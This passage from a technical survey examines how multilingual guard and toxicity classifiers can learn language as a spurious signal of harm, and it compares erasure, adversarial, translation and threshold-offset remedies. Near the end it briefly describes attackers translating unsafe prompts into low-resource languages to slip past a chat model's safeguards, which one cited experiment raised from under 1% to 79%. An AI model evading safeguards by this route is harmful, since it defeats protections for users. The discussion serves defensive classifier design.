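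An experiment from August 2026 shows that a model can contain the language without relying on it for a task. Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, studied two encoders that match images with captions. Both did far worse in languages such as Swahili than in English, and one possible reason was that information about the language crowded out the content. A probe could tell which of 13 languages a caption was in about 99.8% of the time. After the researchers erased the language with LEACE, a method explained below, the probe was right 3% to 5% of the time, which is no better than guessing (7.7%). The table gives the percentage of images for which the encoder ranked the right caption first:

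| | MetaCLIP-2, high-resource | MetaCLIP-2, low-resource | SigLIP-2, high-resource | SigLIP-2, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1 | 44.1 | 63.3 | 21.7 |
| Language erased | 77.5 | 43.0 | 64.0 | 21.6 |
| 12 random directions erased | 78.2 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 21.8 |

No result changed by more than 1.5 points, and erasing random directions had about the same effect. But replacing part of the encoder's internal activity for a Swahili caption with the activity for its English translation, three blocks before the end of the network, raised the Swahili score on MetaCLIP-2 from 22.1% to 69.1%. The encoder's problem therefore seems to be that it processes Swahili poorly.

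Matching images with captions is a different task from text classification, and language didn't predict the right answer in it. When labels are skewed across languages, language does help predict them, so erasing language information could greatly change the output of a classifier trained on those labels.

### Subtracting each language's mean

The simplest way to remove language is to average the representations of all Hindi training prompts, subtract this average from every Hindi prompt, and do the same for English. In the example, this turns m into 0 for every prompt. Unfortunately, it also changes s, because most of the Hindi prompts are harmful. With a mean of 0.5 for harmful prompts and −0.5 for harmless ones, the average of s is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 in Hindi and −0.4 in English. Subtracting these averages gives:

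| Cell | Original mean of s | After subtracting the ordinary average | After subtracting a balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful Hindi | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Harmless Hindi | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Harmful English | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Harmless English | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

After the ordinary averages are subtracted, an English prompt scores 0.8 higher than an equally suspicious Hindi one, so the offset has reversed. Accuracy on balanced data is 67.8%, compared with 69.1% for the content signal alone. The better the encoder represents harm, the more this subtraction lowers accuracy. If the means of s are ±4.5 and its variance is 9, accuracy on balanced data falls from 93.3% to 80.7%.

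The balanced average in the last column avoids this. The developer averages the harmful and the harmless Hindi prompts separately, then takes the midpoint. Another option is to estimate each language's average from translations of the same neutral texts, but this assumes that the language shifts neutral and harmful texts equally. Either way, the developer has to know the language of each new text to subtract the right average.

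### Linear erasure

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes language without needing to know the language of a new text. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at predicting a property if, and only if, the average representation is the same for every value of that property. For language, the formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

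where x is the representation of a text and μ is the average over all texts. W rescales the representation so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P keeps only the part that is correlated with language, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x. With two languages, it removes a single direction. Of all linear edits that make the averages equal, this one changes the representations least, as measured by the mean squared distance.

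The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose a number in the representation is always −1 or 1 for English prompts and −3 or 3 for Hindi ones. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier can't use this number to tell the languages apart, but a network with hidden layers can learn that values further than 2 from zero always mean Hindi. Erasure is therefore safest just before a linear classification layer.

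LEACE also has the same problem with skewed labels as ordinary averages do, because it makes the averages over all prompts equal. In November 2026, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable and measured it on chest X-rays. Their classifiers had to detect a collapsed lung, and the property to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat one. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. That is almost the same skew as in the running example. They compared LEACE with a version of their own that erases the tube separately within each diagnosis:

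| Representation | AUC for collapsed lung, linear classifier | AUC for collapsed lung, small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 | 0.918 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.897 |
| LEACE within each diagnosis | 0.865 | 0.903 |

About 73% of the linear classifier's drop in AUC under LEACE came from comparing images with a tube to images without one. He et al. give a formula for this drop. If the classes are Δ standard deviations apart and the base rates differ by β, the AUC for pairs that follow the skew falls from Φ(Δ/√2) to Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2). In the running example, Δ is 1 and β is 0.8, so the chance that a harmful Hindi prompt outscores a harmless English one would fall from 0.76 with the content signal alone to 0.56.

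Applied to language, the new version would remove both the direction in which Hindi and English differ among harmful prompts and the one in which they differ among harmless prompts. It therefore needs enough examples of every combination of language and label. Even in the X-ray data, only 170 images had a tube but no collapsed lung. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly related, the new version helped noticeably only where the relation was strong. If language and label are only weakly related, ordinary LEACE would probably do little harm.

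Neither version removed all the information about the tube. Among cases with the same diagnosis, nonlinear classifiers could still detect the tube with an AUC of about 0.77. After erasure within each label, a language probe will also score above chance on harmful and harmless prompts combined, because harm itself predicts the language. In the running example, a perfect detector of harm would predict "Hindi" with an AUC of 0.9. A developer should therefore test the probe on harmful and harmless prompts separately.

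### Adversarial training with gradient reversal

Adversarial training changes the encoder while it learns the task, whereas erasure edits a finished representation. The developer adds a second, small classifier, called a discriminator, and trains it to recognise the language from the encoder's representation. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator passes the representation forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient that comes back by −λ. The reversed gradient updates the encoder in a direction that makes the language harder to recognise, and λ sets the weight of this goal relative to the main task.

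Researchers developed methods for removing language information mainly to transfer a classifier to a language that has no labelled data. *Adversarial Learning with Contextual Embeddings for Zero-resource Cross-lingual Classification and NER* (2019) used labelled English text and unlabelled text in a second language to make mBERT's representations less specific to either language. All the labelled texts were in English, so a text's language could not predict its label. The study therefore tests transfer, not whether the method stops a classifier from learning language instead of its target.

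Jung and van der Plas tried gradient reversal and a related method, entropy maximisation, on skewed data. They report in a footnote that these methods "prevented the model from learning", but they give no settings or scores.

### Why full independence limits accuracy

Suppose adversarial training succeeds completely on the running example, so that the representations of Hindi and English prompts have the same distribution. Any classifier that uses them must then flag the same share q of prompts in both languages. But 90% of the Hindi prompts are harmful, so its error rate in Hindi is at least |0.9 − q|. If it flags half of them, for example, it misses at least 40%. In English, where 10% are harmful, the error rate is at least |q − 0.1|. Whatever q is,

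error rate in Hindi + error rate in English ≥ |0.9 − q| + |q − 0.1| ≥ 0.8.

Each language has half of the prompts, so accuracy on the training data cannot exceed 60%. A classifier that always answers "harmful" gets 50%. Even a classifier that identified harm perfectly, without using the prompt's language, would violate the condition, because it would correctly flag 90% of the Hindi prompts and 10% of the English ones.

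*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves this bound for any two groups. It also shows that when independence is only partial, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least the gap in base rates minus the gap in flagging rates. If the classifier's flagging rate is 30 percentage points higher for Hindi prompts than for English ones, the sum is at least 0.5, so accuracy can reach 75%.

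One study tested adversarial training on US census data, using a model that predicted whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much. The strongest setting reduced the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions from 18.9 percentage points to 2.8, but raised the error rate from 15.7% to 20.1%.

A more general theorem comes from Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. If the labels differ between two groups at least as much as the representations do, then

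error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ ½ (d_labels − d_representations)².

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the running example, d_labels is 0.73. With identical representations, the theorem gives a lower bound of about 0.27, which is much weaker than 0.8. But the theorem also applies to imperfectly matched representations, and it doesn't require knowing how often a particular classifier flags each group.

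Zhao and colleagues also used gradient reversal to transfer digit recognition from one image collection to another with different proportions of each digit. Accuracy on the new collection rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the original collection kept improving.

These bounds don't fully explain why Jung and van der Plas's models stopped learning, because their data was less skewed. By the same reasoning, accuracy on their skewed training data could be at most about 83% for sentence pairs and 80% for reviews. After balanced training, mBERT's test accuracy was only 81% for sentence pairs and 58% for reviews, so making its representations fully independent of language would still have left it plenty to learn.

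Unstable training may be a better explanation. *Adversarial Deep Averaging Networks for Cross-Lingual Sentiment Classification* (2016) found gradient reversal less stable and less accurate than a variant that gives the discriminator extra updates. An encoder can also prevent any discriminator from identifying the language by giving every text the same representation, but this removes the information needed for the task. If λ was too large, mBERT's representations may have become nearly identical.

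### Independence within each label

The conflict disappears if the representation only has to be independent of language among harmful prompts and, separately, among harmless ones. A classifier then flags the same share t of harmful prompts in both languages and the same share f of harmless ones, so it flags 0.9t + 0.1f of the Hindi prompts and 0.1t + 0.9f of the English ones. A perfect classifier, with t = 1 and f = 0, meets this condition and flags 90% of the Hindi prompts and 10% of the English ones.

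In the running example, s meets this condition and m doesn't. A classifier that sees only s can't learn a language offset, because nothing in s distinguishes a harmless Hindi prompt from a harmless English one. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) likewise proposes matching representations within each label, and calls methods that match them overall "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ".

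For adversarial training, a developer could use one discriminator for harmful texts and another for harmless ones. Or they could apply per-language class weights to both the main task and the discriminator, making the weighted base rates equal across languages so that full independence from language no longer limits accuracy. Zhao and Gordon suggest balancing base rates by weighting for future work.

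Even making representations independent of language only within each label can remove too much information. Abuse based on caste is far more common in Hindi than in German, so a discriminator could identify hateful texts as Hindi by their topic. Training would then push the encoder to discard information about caste, which the classifier needs.

### Do harm and language overlap inside a model?

Language information is easier to remove if the model represents it separately from the target. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (August 2026), Upadhyaya and Sikdar measured this separation in three chat models and eight languages. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many features, each with its own direction. For each layer and language, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer from the model and the five that best identified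 the language. They matched each harm feature with the most similar language feature and averaged the similarities. A value of 0 means the directions are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical.

In the late layers, where the harm features were strongest, the average similarity was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.34 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Gemma 2 9B, it was only 0.08 to 0.13, depending on the language. Switching off the harm features in Hindi made all three models give fewer harmful answers. Llama and Qwen also drifted away from Hindi and became less fluent, while Gemma's Hindi stayed largely intact.

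An overlap of this size doesn't rule out erasure. If a harm direction has a similarity of 0.30 with a language direction, removing the language direction shortens the harm direction by only about 5%, since √(1 − 0.30²) = 0.954. In Qwen's late layers, the similarity for Hindi was 0.57, so removing the Hindi direction would shorten the harm direction by 18%. Removing several language directions at once could shorten it more.

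These harm features predict a chat model's own behaviour, and a guard model might represent harmful prompts differently. The study also doesn't measure a language confound, because a model can store harm and language in similar directions without scoring harmless Hindi prompts too high. A developer can directly measure how much erasure worsens harm detection by comparing the AUC within each language before and after.

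### Choosing a layer that languages share

A less invasive approach is to train the classifier on a layer where translations already have similar representations. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) built a guard model this way in *OMNIGUARD*. For each layer of Llama 3.3 70B, they calculated the average similarity between English sentences and their translations, then subtracted the average similarity between English sentences and unrelated sentences in the other language. The difference was largest at layer 57, so they trained a small neural network on that layer's output, using 2,800 English prompts, half of them harmful, and their translations.

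Average accuracy on four toxicity datasets depended on the layer used. It was 64.4% with layer 10, 73.4% with layer 57, 68.3% with layer 75 and 59.1% with the last layer. On six multilingual benchmarks, OmniGuard averaged 86.4% and PolyGuard averaged 83.2%.

That lead is weak evidence about false positives. Four of the six benchmarks seem to contain almost only harmful prompts, since a classifier in the same comparison that rarely flags anything scored below 0.3% on each of them. OmniGuard averaged 94.1% on these four and PolyGuard 88.2%, but a guard that flagged everything would have scored close to 100%. On the other two, which contain both harmful and harmless texts in Thai and Ukrainian, OmniGuard was two to three points less accurate than PolyGuard.

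Verma and colleagues balanced the labels in English and translated both classes, so the training data had no language-label skew either. The results measure accuracy across languages, not resistance to a language confound. A layer can have a high similarity score and still encode language. If every Hindi representation were shifted by the same amount, both averages in the score would fall, and much of the effect would cancel out. A classifier trained on skewed labels could still use that shift.

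Jung and van der Plas's study is the only one discussed here that trained text classifiers on data with language-label skew, and its attempts to remove language information failed. He et al. measured and partly removed a similar confound in images. The obvious next experiment is to apply their within-label erasure to the skewed reviews and sentence pairs, just before the classification layer, and retrain that layer. A paired translation test would then show how much of the offset remains, and the error rates in each cell would show how much the erasure reduced accuracy.

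## Does translating everything into one language solve the problem?

If a classifier receives only English text, it can't treat Hindi as a sign of harm. A developer can arrange this by having the system detect each text's language and translate anything that isn't in English before it reaches the classifier. Whether this removes the language confound depends on the classifier's training data.

### What the classifier learned from

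The simplest choice is a classifier that learned only from texts people wrote in English, since it never sees any language-label skew.

Translation also helps a developer who already has a classifier trained on skewed data in several languages, because every text then gets the English offset. For example, the early guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* would have received the Chinese remark about the weather in English. In the running example, the English offset is −2.197. If translation preserved the content perfectly, the classifier would flag 0.35% of harmless prompts and 4.5% of harmful ones in both languages. It would treat the languages equally but miss nearly all the harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold by 2.197 in log-odds would fix this, because every score is too low by that amount.

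The problem returns if the developer translates the skewed training set itself and translation artefacts let the classifier recognise which prompts were originally in Hindi.

Murauer, Tschuggnall and Specht (2021), in *On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation*, tested how well a classifier can identify the source language of machine-translated text. They used Google and Microsoft to translate sentences from nine languages into English and added English originals. A simple classifier that counted short sequences of letters in texts of 5 to 50 words identified the source language 34% of the time for Google and 44% for Microsoft, compared with 10% for guessing. When there were only two options, one of them untranslated English, it was right more than 85% of the time on Microsoft's translations. At 85% accuracy, the offset for a prompt that looks translated would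 be ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27, more than half of the original 2.197.

Later machine translation systems also leave traces in their output. Valentini and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B translate European Parliament speeches into English, and their classifier recognised about 93% of the long translated passages as translations.

Names and topics can also reveal a text's original language. Borah and colleagues studied a classifier that separates original German from German translated from Spanish. Earlier work had found that such a classifier used Spanish place names as a clue, but masking names lowered its accuracy only from 92% to 89%. The masking tool missed some names, but even a version given only grammatical categories, such as "adverb" or "article", was right 78% of the time. Deleting names from the training data is therefore not enough. A developer who trains on translations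 should record each text's original language and balance or weight the labels by it, just as for untranslated texts.

### Translation against direct classification

*Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. It tests 27 pipelines, built from five translation systems and nine toxicity classifiers, on human-written, human-labelled texts in 17 languages. Eight of the classifiers are fine-tuned encoders, and the ninth is Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to judge toxicity. None of the classifiers had been trained on translations.

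For each language, the researchers took the translation pipeline with the highest AUC and compared it with the best encoder that read the original text. Some of these encoders had trained on the same dataset as the test texts. The others had trained on different data, which is the usual situation for a language with few labelled texts. These are the AUCs for 11 of the languages:

| Language | Original text, encoder trained on other data | Original text, encoder trained on the same dataset | English translation |
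|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | – | 0.79 |
| Italian | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Thai | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| French | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Amharic | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Across all 17 languages, translation beat the encoders trained on other data in 13 of 16 cases and those trained on the same dataset in 3 of 7. This comparison favored translation, because the researchers used the test data to pick the best results and translation offered more combinations to pick from. When they used the same multilingual encoder for both approaches, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

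The other six languages are Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu. Their AUCs were 0.38 to 0.46 for the original texts and 0.44 to 0.49 for the translations, so even the best pipelines did worse than guessing. The five Indian languages have over 5,000 test texts each, which rules out bad luck. Reversed labels are one possible explanation. Four of translation's 13 wins are in these six languages and mean very little. Translation also wins in nine of the remaining ten languages.

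*Translate, then Detect* also reports that translation helps more in languages with more text on the web and with better machine translation. The specialised translation model NLLB was more sensitive to both factors than the general language models. These findings are plausible, but the evidence from languages with little web text is shaky, because the seven with the least are Amharic and the six with AUCs below 0.5. Amharic has the least text of all, yet it has the highest score in the table, with translations by the small Llama 3.1 8B, a result that needs checking.

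Llama judged texts slightly better when given translations instead of the originals. Translating the texts and then classifying them with an encoder worked better than Llama in six of seven low-resource languages. But the Llama model tested was a small one from 2024, and stronger models may do better.

These results don't show whether translation removes a language confound. The study reports AUC within each language, which can't reveal an offset in scores between languages. It also reports accuracy for the comparisons with the judge, but it doesn't report any false positive rates.

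### X-Guard, a guard model with a translator

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) covers 132 languages by translating text into English before a guard model classifies it. The guard model is a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, trained on about 100,000 English texts that several other models had labelled by vote. The translator is mBART-50, which could already translate 49 languages into English. Upadhayay and Behzadan extended it to 132 languages using 39,000 English model responses that Google had translated.

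They tested the system on 500 English responses and on Google's translations of them. Accuracy was 97.2% in English and 70.4% in the other languages. The guard flagged 23% of harmless texts in the other languages, compared with 1% in English, and missed 35% of harmful texts, compared with 4% in English. Language-label skew can't have caused this, since the guard learned only from English, but the effect is the same for someone whose harmless message it blocks.

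The study doesn't give false positive rates for individual languages, but it does give accuracy, precision and F1. Together these roughly determine the error rates, so the last two columns are estimates except in the English row:

| Language | Accuracy | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 1% | 96% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | about 13% | about 84% |
| German | 82.8% | about 14% | about 80% |
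| Spanish | 70.8% | about 23% | about 66% |
| Bambara | 54.4% | about 22% | about 35% |
| Yiddish | 50.6% | about 20% | about 27% |

Among languages other than English, accuracy is highest in Hindi and lowest in Yiddish, where the guard flags harmful texts only slightly more often than harmless ones. This looks like the result of the translator translating Yiddish poorly rather than an offset.

The Spanish result is surprisingly poor for a language with so much text. Extending the translator to 132 languages made its Spanish translations worse on all three of the study's quality measures, and Upadhayay and Behzadan suspect that adding so many languages degraded the model. Llama Guard 3 8B, which classifies the original text, was right 80.6% of the time in Spanish. In French it was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 70.4% for X-Guard. X-Guard was more accurate than Llama Guard in Hindi,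 Thai, German and Portuguese.

Real messages would probably be harder for X-Guard than the test texts, which were Google translations from English, like the translator's training data. The translator therefore only had to undo a translation. Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that the system has trouble with native slang.

### What gets lost in translation

One of their examples shows how far a translation can drift from the original. A prompt in Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, says that villagers are suffering and asks how to burn down the local government offices. The English version is about the Gaza Strip, moving a family's district office, and damaging a building's foundations. The guard still correctly classified the translation as unsafe, but errors this large can also add a threat to a harmless message, and the guard has no way to detect them.

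Even a competent translation can change the label a classifier gives a text. Bell and colleagues point out that slurs and taboos often have no direct equivalent in another language. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five language models label Urdu texts as hateful, offensive or normal, once in the original and once in English translation. The label changed for 16% to 32% of the texts, depending on the model. On a sample of 125 texts, three of the models gave Google's and NLLB's translations of the same text different labels 14% to 23% of the time. The models also flagged 2% to 10% of the texts in English but not in Urdu. Some of these may be abuse that the models missed in Urdu, and others may be harmless texts that sound harsher in English.

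Translation can also lose irony and cultural references. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested models on hateful memes from six language communities and found that translating the captions made detection worse. This test is harsher than translating inputs in a text pipeline, because the researchers translated captions into all the other languages, not just English, and left the words inside the images unchanged, so a meme could end up in two languages.

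When a translation model refuses to translate abuse, the classifier receives a polite English refusal instead and will probably label it harmless. Bell and colleagues reduced this problem by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on translation examples, which lowered its refusal rate in every language. They checked a sample of texts that the original model seemed to have refused, and the fine-tuned model had translated all of them. Fine-tuning raised the AUC in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of text, but could lower it in low-resource languages.

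Language detection, the first step, is difficult when a text contains more than one language. Upadhayay and Behzadan split each text into segments, detect the language of each, and translate neighbouring segments in the same language together. They tested this on 100 prompts, each with a question in one language placed between harmless questions in others. The middle question was harmful in half of the prompts. X-Guard classified 83% of the prompts correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3 8B. In one example, the detector mistook Maithili for Hindi, and two harmless questions became one garbled sentence, but the harmful question in Vietnamese kept its meaning. Splitting a text into segments doesn't help when people mix languages within a sentence, as many Hindi and Urdu speakers do with English. Kara-Isitt and colleagues cite earlier work in which translation noticeably worsened detection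 on such text.

Translation also adds delay and cost, because two models run one after the other. Upadhayay and Behzadan list the computing power that X-Guard needs as an obstacle to wide use, though their guard also writes several sentences of reasoning before each verdict. A platform could save money by translating only the languages that its direct classifier handles badly, but it would then have to run two systems and check the false positive rate for each language on the system that handles it.

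## What if the target really is more common in some languages?

Suppose the company deploys its guard model, and 10% of the English prompts it receives are harmful but only 2% of the Hindi ones are. If those rates are real and stable, a guard that ignores the language discards useful information. But a guard that uses the language gives different scores to an English prompt and a Hindi prompt that are otherwise equally suspicious, which is what rebalancing, reweighting and erasure are meant to prevent.

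### Knowing the rates reduces errors

*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) defends using such information with an example from medicine. A positive test is weaker evidence of a disease if the disease is rare among patients with the same background, so a doctor who ignores how common it is will make more wrong diagnoses. Similarly, a text's language can help to classify it when the text itself is ambiguous.

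Suppose the guard has the fairly strong content signal from earlier, with means of ±4.5 and a variance of 9, and receives equal numbers of English and Hindi prompts. To make as few errors as possible, a guard that uses the rate in each language should flag a prompt when the signal exceeds ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197 in English and ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.892 in Hindi. If it uses only the overall rate of 6%, the threshold is ln(0.94/0.06) = 2.752 in both.

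| Threshold | Language | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | Flags that are right | Errors per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | English | 28.0% | 0.78% | 91% | 35.0 |
| Common | Hindi | 28.0% | 0.78% | 65% | 13.3 |
| Per language | English | 22.1% | 1.28% | 87% | 33.7 |
| Per language | Hindi | 42.0% | 0.26% | 82% | 10.9 |

Using a separate threshold for each language reduces the average from 24.2 to 22.3 errors per 1,000 prompts, or by 8%. The gain can be much larger when the content predicts the target less well and the target's rate differs more between languages. In the original running example, using the language raised accuracy from 69.1% to 90.1% on data with the same skew.

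Sun and colleagues tested the idea by training models to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, with the digit's colour as a clue. They varied the relation between colour and label across 21 test sets. Ordinarily trained models did steadily worse as the relation moved away from the one in the training data, while models designed to ignore colour did about equally well on every test set. A model that adjusted to the rates in each test set did as well as the models designed to ignore colour when colour and label were unrelated, and better otherwise.

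Their results on online comments are less favourable. The adjusted model averaged 85.0% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for ordinary training. The most common combination of label and attribute was even more common in the test comments than in training, which helped the ordinary model. Without the adjustment, the same approach raised accuracy in the worst group from 68.2% to 79.3%.

### Who pays for the improvement

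With a separate threshold for each language, the guard flags harmless English prompts about five times as often as harmless Hindi ones. People who write harmless prompts in English are wrongly flagged more often because other people's English prompts are more likely to be harmful. If harmful prompts were more common in Hindi, this would happen to Hindi speakers instead.

Attackers can also exploit the difference by translating their prompts. A harmful prompt has a 22% chance of getting through in English and a 42% chance in Hindi. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites an experiment in which translating unsafe prompts into low-resource languages raised the rate at which they got past a chat model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The cause there was presumably the model's weak understanding of those languages rather than an offset, but attackers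 can exploit either.

If enough attackers switch, the assumed rate for Hindi becomes wrong. Suppose the actual rate rises from 2% to 10% and the company doesn't notice. The guard then makes 44 errors per 1,000 Hindi prompts, instead of the 35 it would make with the common threshold.

Language may also be the wrong unit for setting offsets. According to *HateDay*, 1.7% of tweets from India were hateful, but only 0.2% of those from Kenya, although English is the main language on Twitter in both countries. The odds of a tweet being hateful differ by a factor of almost nine between these countries, compared with a little over three between German and Indonesian. A single offset for English would fit neither country. These figures come from a single day, so we can't tell from them whether the differences are stable.

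### Train without skew, then add the rates

The company doesn't have to settle any of this during training. It can train on balanced data or with per-language class weights, so that the model learns what harmful content looks like, and decide afterwards whether to add an offset for each language. For any language,

corrected log-odds = model's log-odds − ln[p_train / (1 − p_train)] + ln[p_use / (1 − p_use)].

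Here p_train is the share of training prompts in that language that are harmful (after any weighting), and p_use is the share the company expects in use. The formula replaces the old offset with the new one without changing the content term.

Applied to the optimal classifier from the running example, the correction for Hindi is −2.197 − 3.892 = −6.089. For English it is 2.197 − 2.197 = 0, because 10% of the English prompts are harmful both in training and in use. A prompt whose content gives no evidence either way shows the effect most clearly:

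| Language | Probability of harm after skewed training | After balanced training | Corrected for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Hindi | 90% | 50% | 2% |

In theory, the company could skip the balanced training and correct the skewed model afterward, but a network that relied on the language may have learned too little about the content. Sun and colleagues therefore build an adjustment for the skew into training.

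They also found it important to calibrate the model first, so that about 80% of texts with a score of 0.8 are positive. Suppose an overconfident model doubles all its log-odds. Its Hindi offset is then 4.394, and subtracting 2.197 removes only half of it.

If the company decides against using the language, it can set p_use to the same value for every language, so that equally suspicious prompts get equal scores. Either way, an auditor can inspect the offset, and the company can change it without retraining.

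### Finding the rate in use

Sun and colleagues estimate the new rates from unlabelled data. Their method starts with the training rates, corrects every score, and averages the corrected probabilities to get new rates. It repeats the correction and averaging until the rates stop changing.

When harm is rare, a small error in the false positive rate can greatly change such estimates. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful Hindi prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones. If it flags 6.7% of all Hindi prompts, the harmful share must be (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 2%. But if the guard actually flags 6% of harmless prompts, the harmful share is only 0.8%, and if it flags 4%, the share is 3.1%.

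Asking Hindi speakers to label a random sample is safer. If they find 20 harmful prompts among 1,000, the 95% interval for the rate is about 1.3% to 3.1%. That is still an uncertainty of roughly ±0.45 in log-odds, and the company would have to label new samples to notice changes in the rate.

### Equal error rates or equally reliable flags

Suppose the guard catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones in both languages. Of 1,000 English prompts, 100 are harmful. The guard flags 90 of those and 45 of the 900 harmless ones, so an English flag is correct 67% of the time. Of 1,000 Hindi prompts, 20 are harmful. The guard flags 18 of those and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so a Hindi flag is correct only 27% of the time. A moderator who trusts all flags equally will wrongly punish a much larger share of flagged Hindi speakers than of flagged English speakers.

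Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict follows from an identity that holds for every classifier:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate.

Here p is the base rate, precision is the share of flags that are correct, and the detection rate is the share of positives the classifier catches. If two groups have the same precision but different values of p, they can't have both the same false positive rate and the same detection rate.

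Her example was COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had called it biased because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company that developed it, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended, so a score that was equally reliable for both groups could not also have the same error rates for both.

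Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Their three conditions are calibrated scores in each group, the same average score for positives in both groups, and the same average score for negatives in both groups. All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. They can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

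*Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that detection and precision can both be equal across groups if the false positive rates differ. In the example, the guard would have to flag only 0.9% of harmless Hindi prompts while still catching 90% of harmful ones. No threshold can achieve that, because the guard would have to separate harmful from harmless prompts better in Hindi than in English. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts are normally distributed with the same spread, raising the Hindi threshold until 67% of flags are correct lowers the false positive rate to 0.7%, but it also lowers detection from 90% to 68%.

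Which kind of equality matters more depends on what happens after the classifier flags a text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. A doctor who applies one threshold to a clinical score needs the score to be calibrated.

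Automatic blocking is closer to detention than to screening, because a harmless user who is flagged loses access to the service and can't see how reliable flags are on average. Applying the same threshold for every language to language-neutral scores therefore seems the better default for blocking, even if it causes some extra errors.

The choice between two thresholds matters less when people review the texts. Reviewers read particular languages, so each language can have its own queue. Adding an offset to a language's scores doesn't change the order within its queue, only how many reviewers it needs. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores in their language. When they simulated moderation with the staff numbers that platforms report, English, French and German users saw noticeably less hate, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained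 "effectively unmoderated". For users of those three languages, the number of reviewers matters more than the choice of threshold.

A common threshold gives equal error rates only if scores mean the same thing in every language. Sabadin and colleagues tested an open toxicity classifier in eleven languages on harmless statements that resemble hate. Its typical score for them ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. A separate threshold for each language could compensate for such differences without any assumption about base rates. But it wouldn't make this classifier good, because the classifier ranked implicit hate above the harmless statements only 52% to 64% of the time. With so little separation, raising the threshold to flag fewer harmless statements would also let through much more hate.

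### Are the observed rates real?

Before adding an offset, a developer needs to know that the rates reflect what people write, rather than how someone built a dataset. The rate in a dataset can be very different from the rate in what people write. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained and tested hate speech classifiers on existing datasets in 14 languages. About half of the training texts in every language are hateful, largely because the researchers sampled them that way. In the test sets, the share is 30% for Urdu and 62.5% for Spanish. A developer who used the test-set shares as base rates would multiply the odds of hate by almost four for Spanish relative to Urdu.

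Filtering can also create differences between languages. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) built JQL, which scores the educational value of web pages in 35 languages, to select training text for language models. They applied it to FineWeb2, a web collection with its own rule-based filters. The Lithuanian pages that passed these filters scored much higher on average than pages in other languages. Ali and colleagues conclude that the filters don't produce the same level of quality in every language. A classifier trained on the filtered pages could learn to treat Lithuanian as a sign of educational text, a pattern that may not hold for Lithuanian web pages in general.

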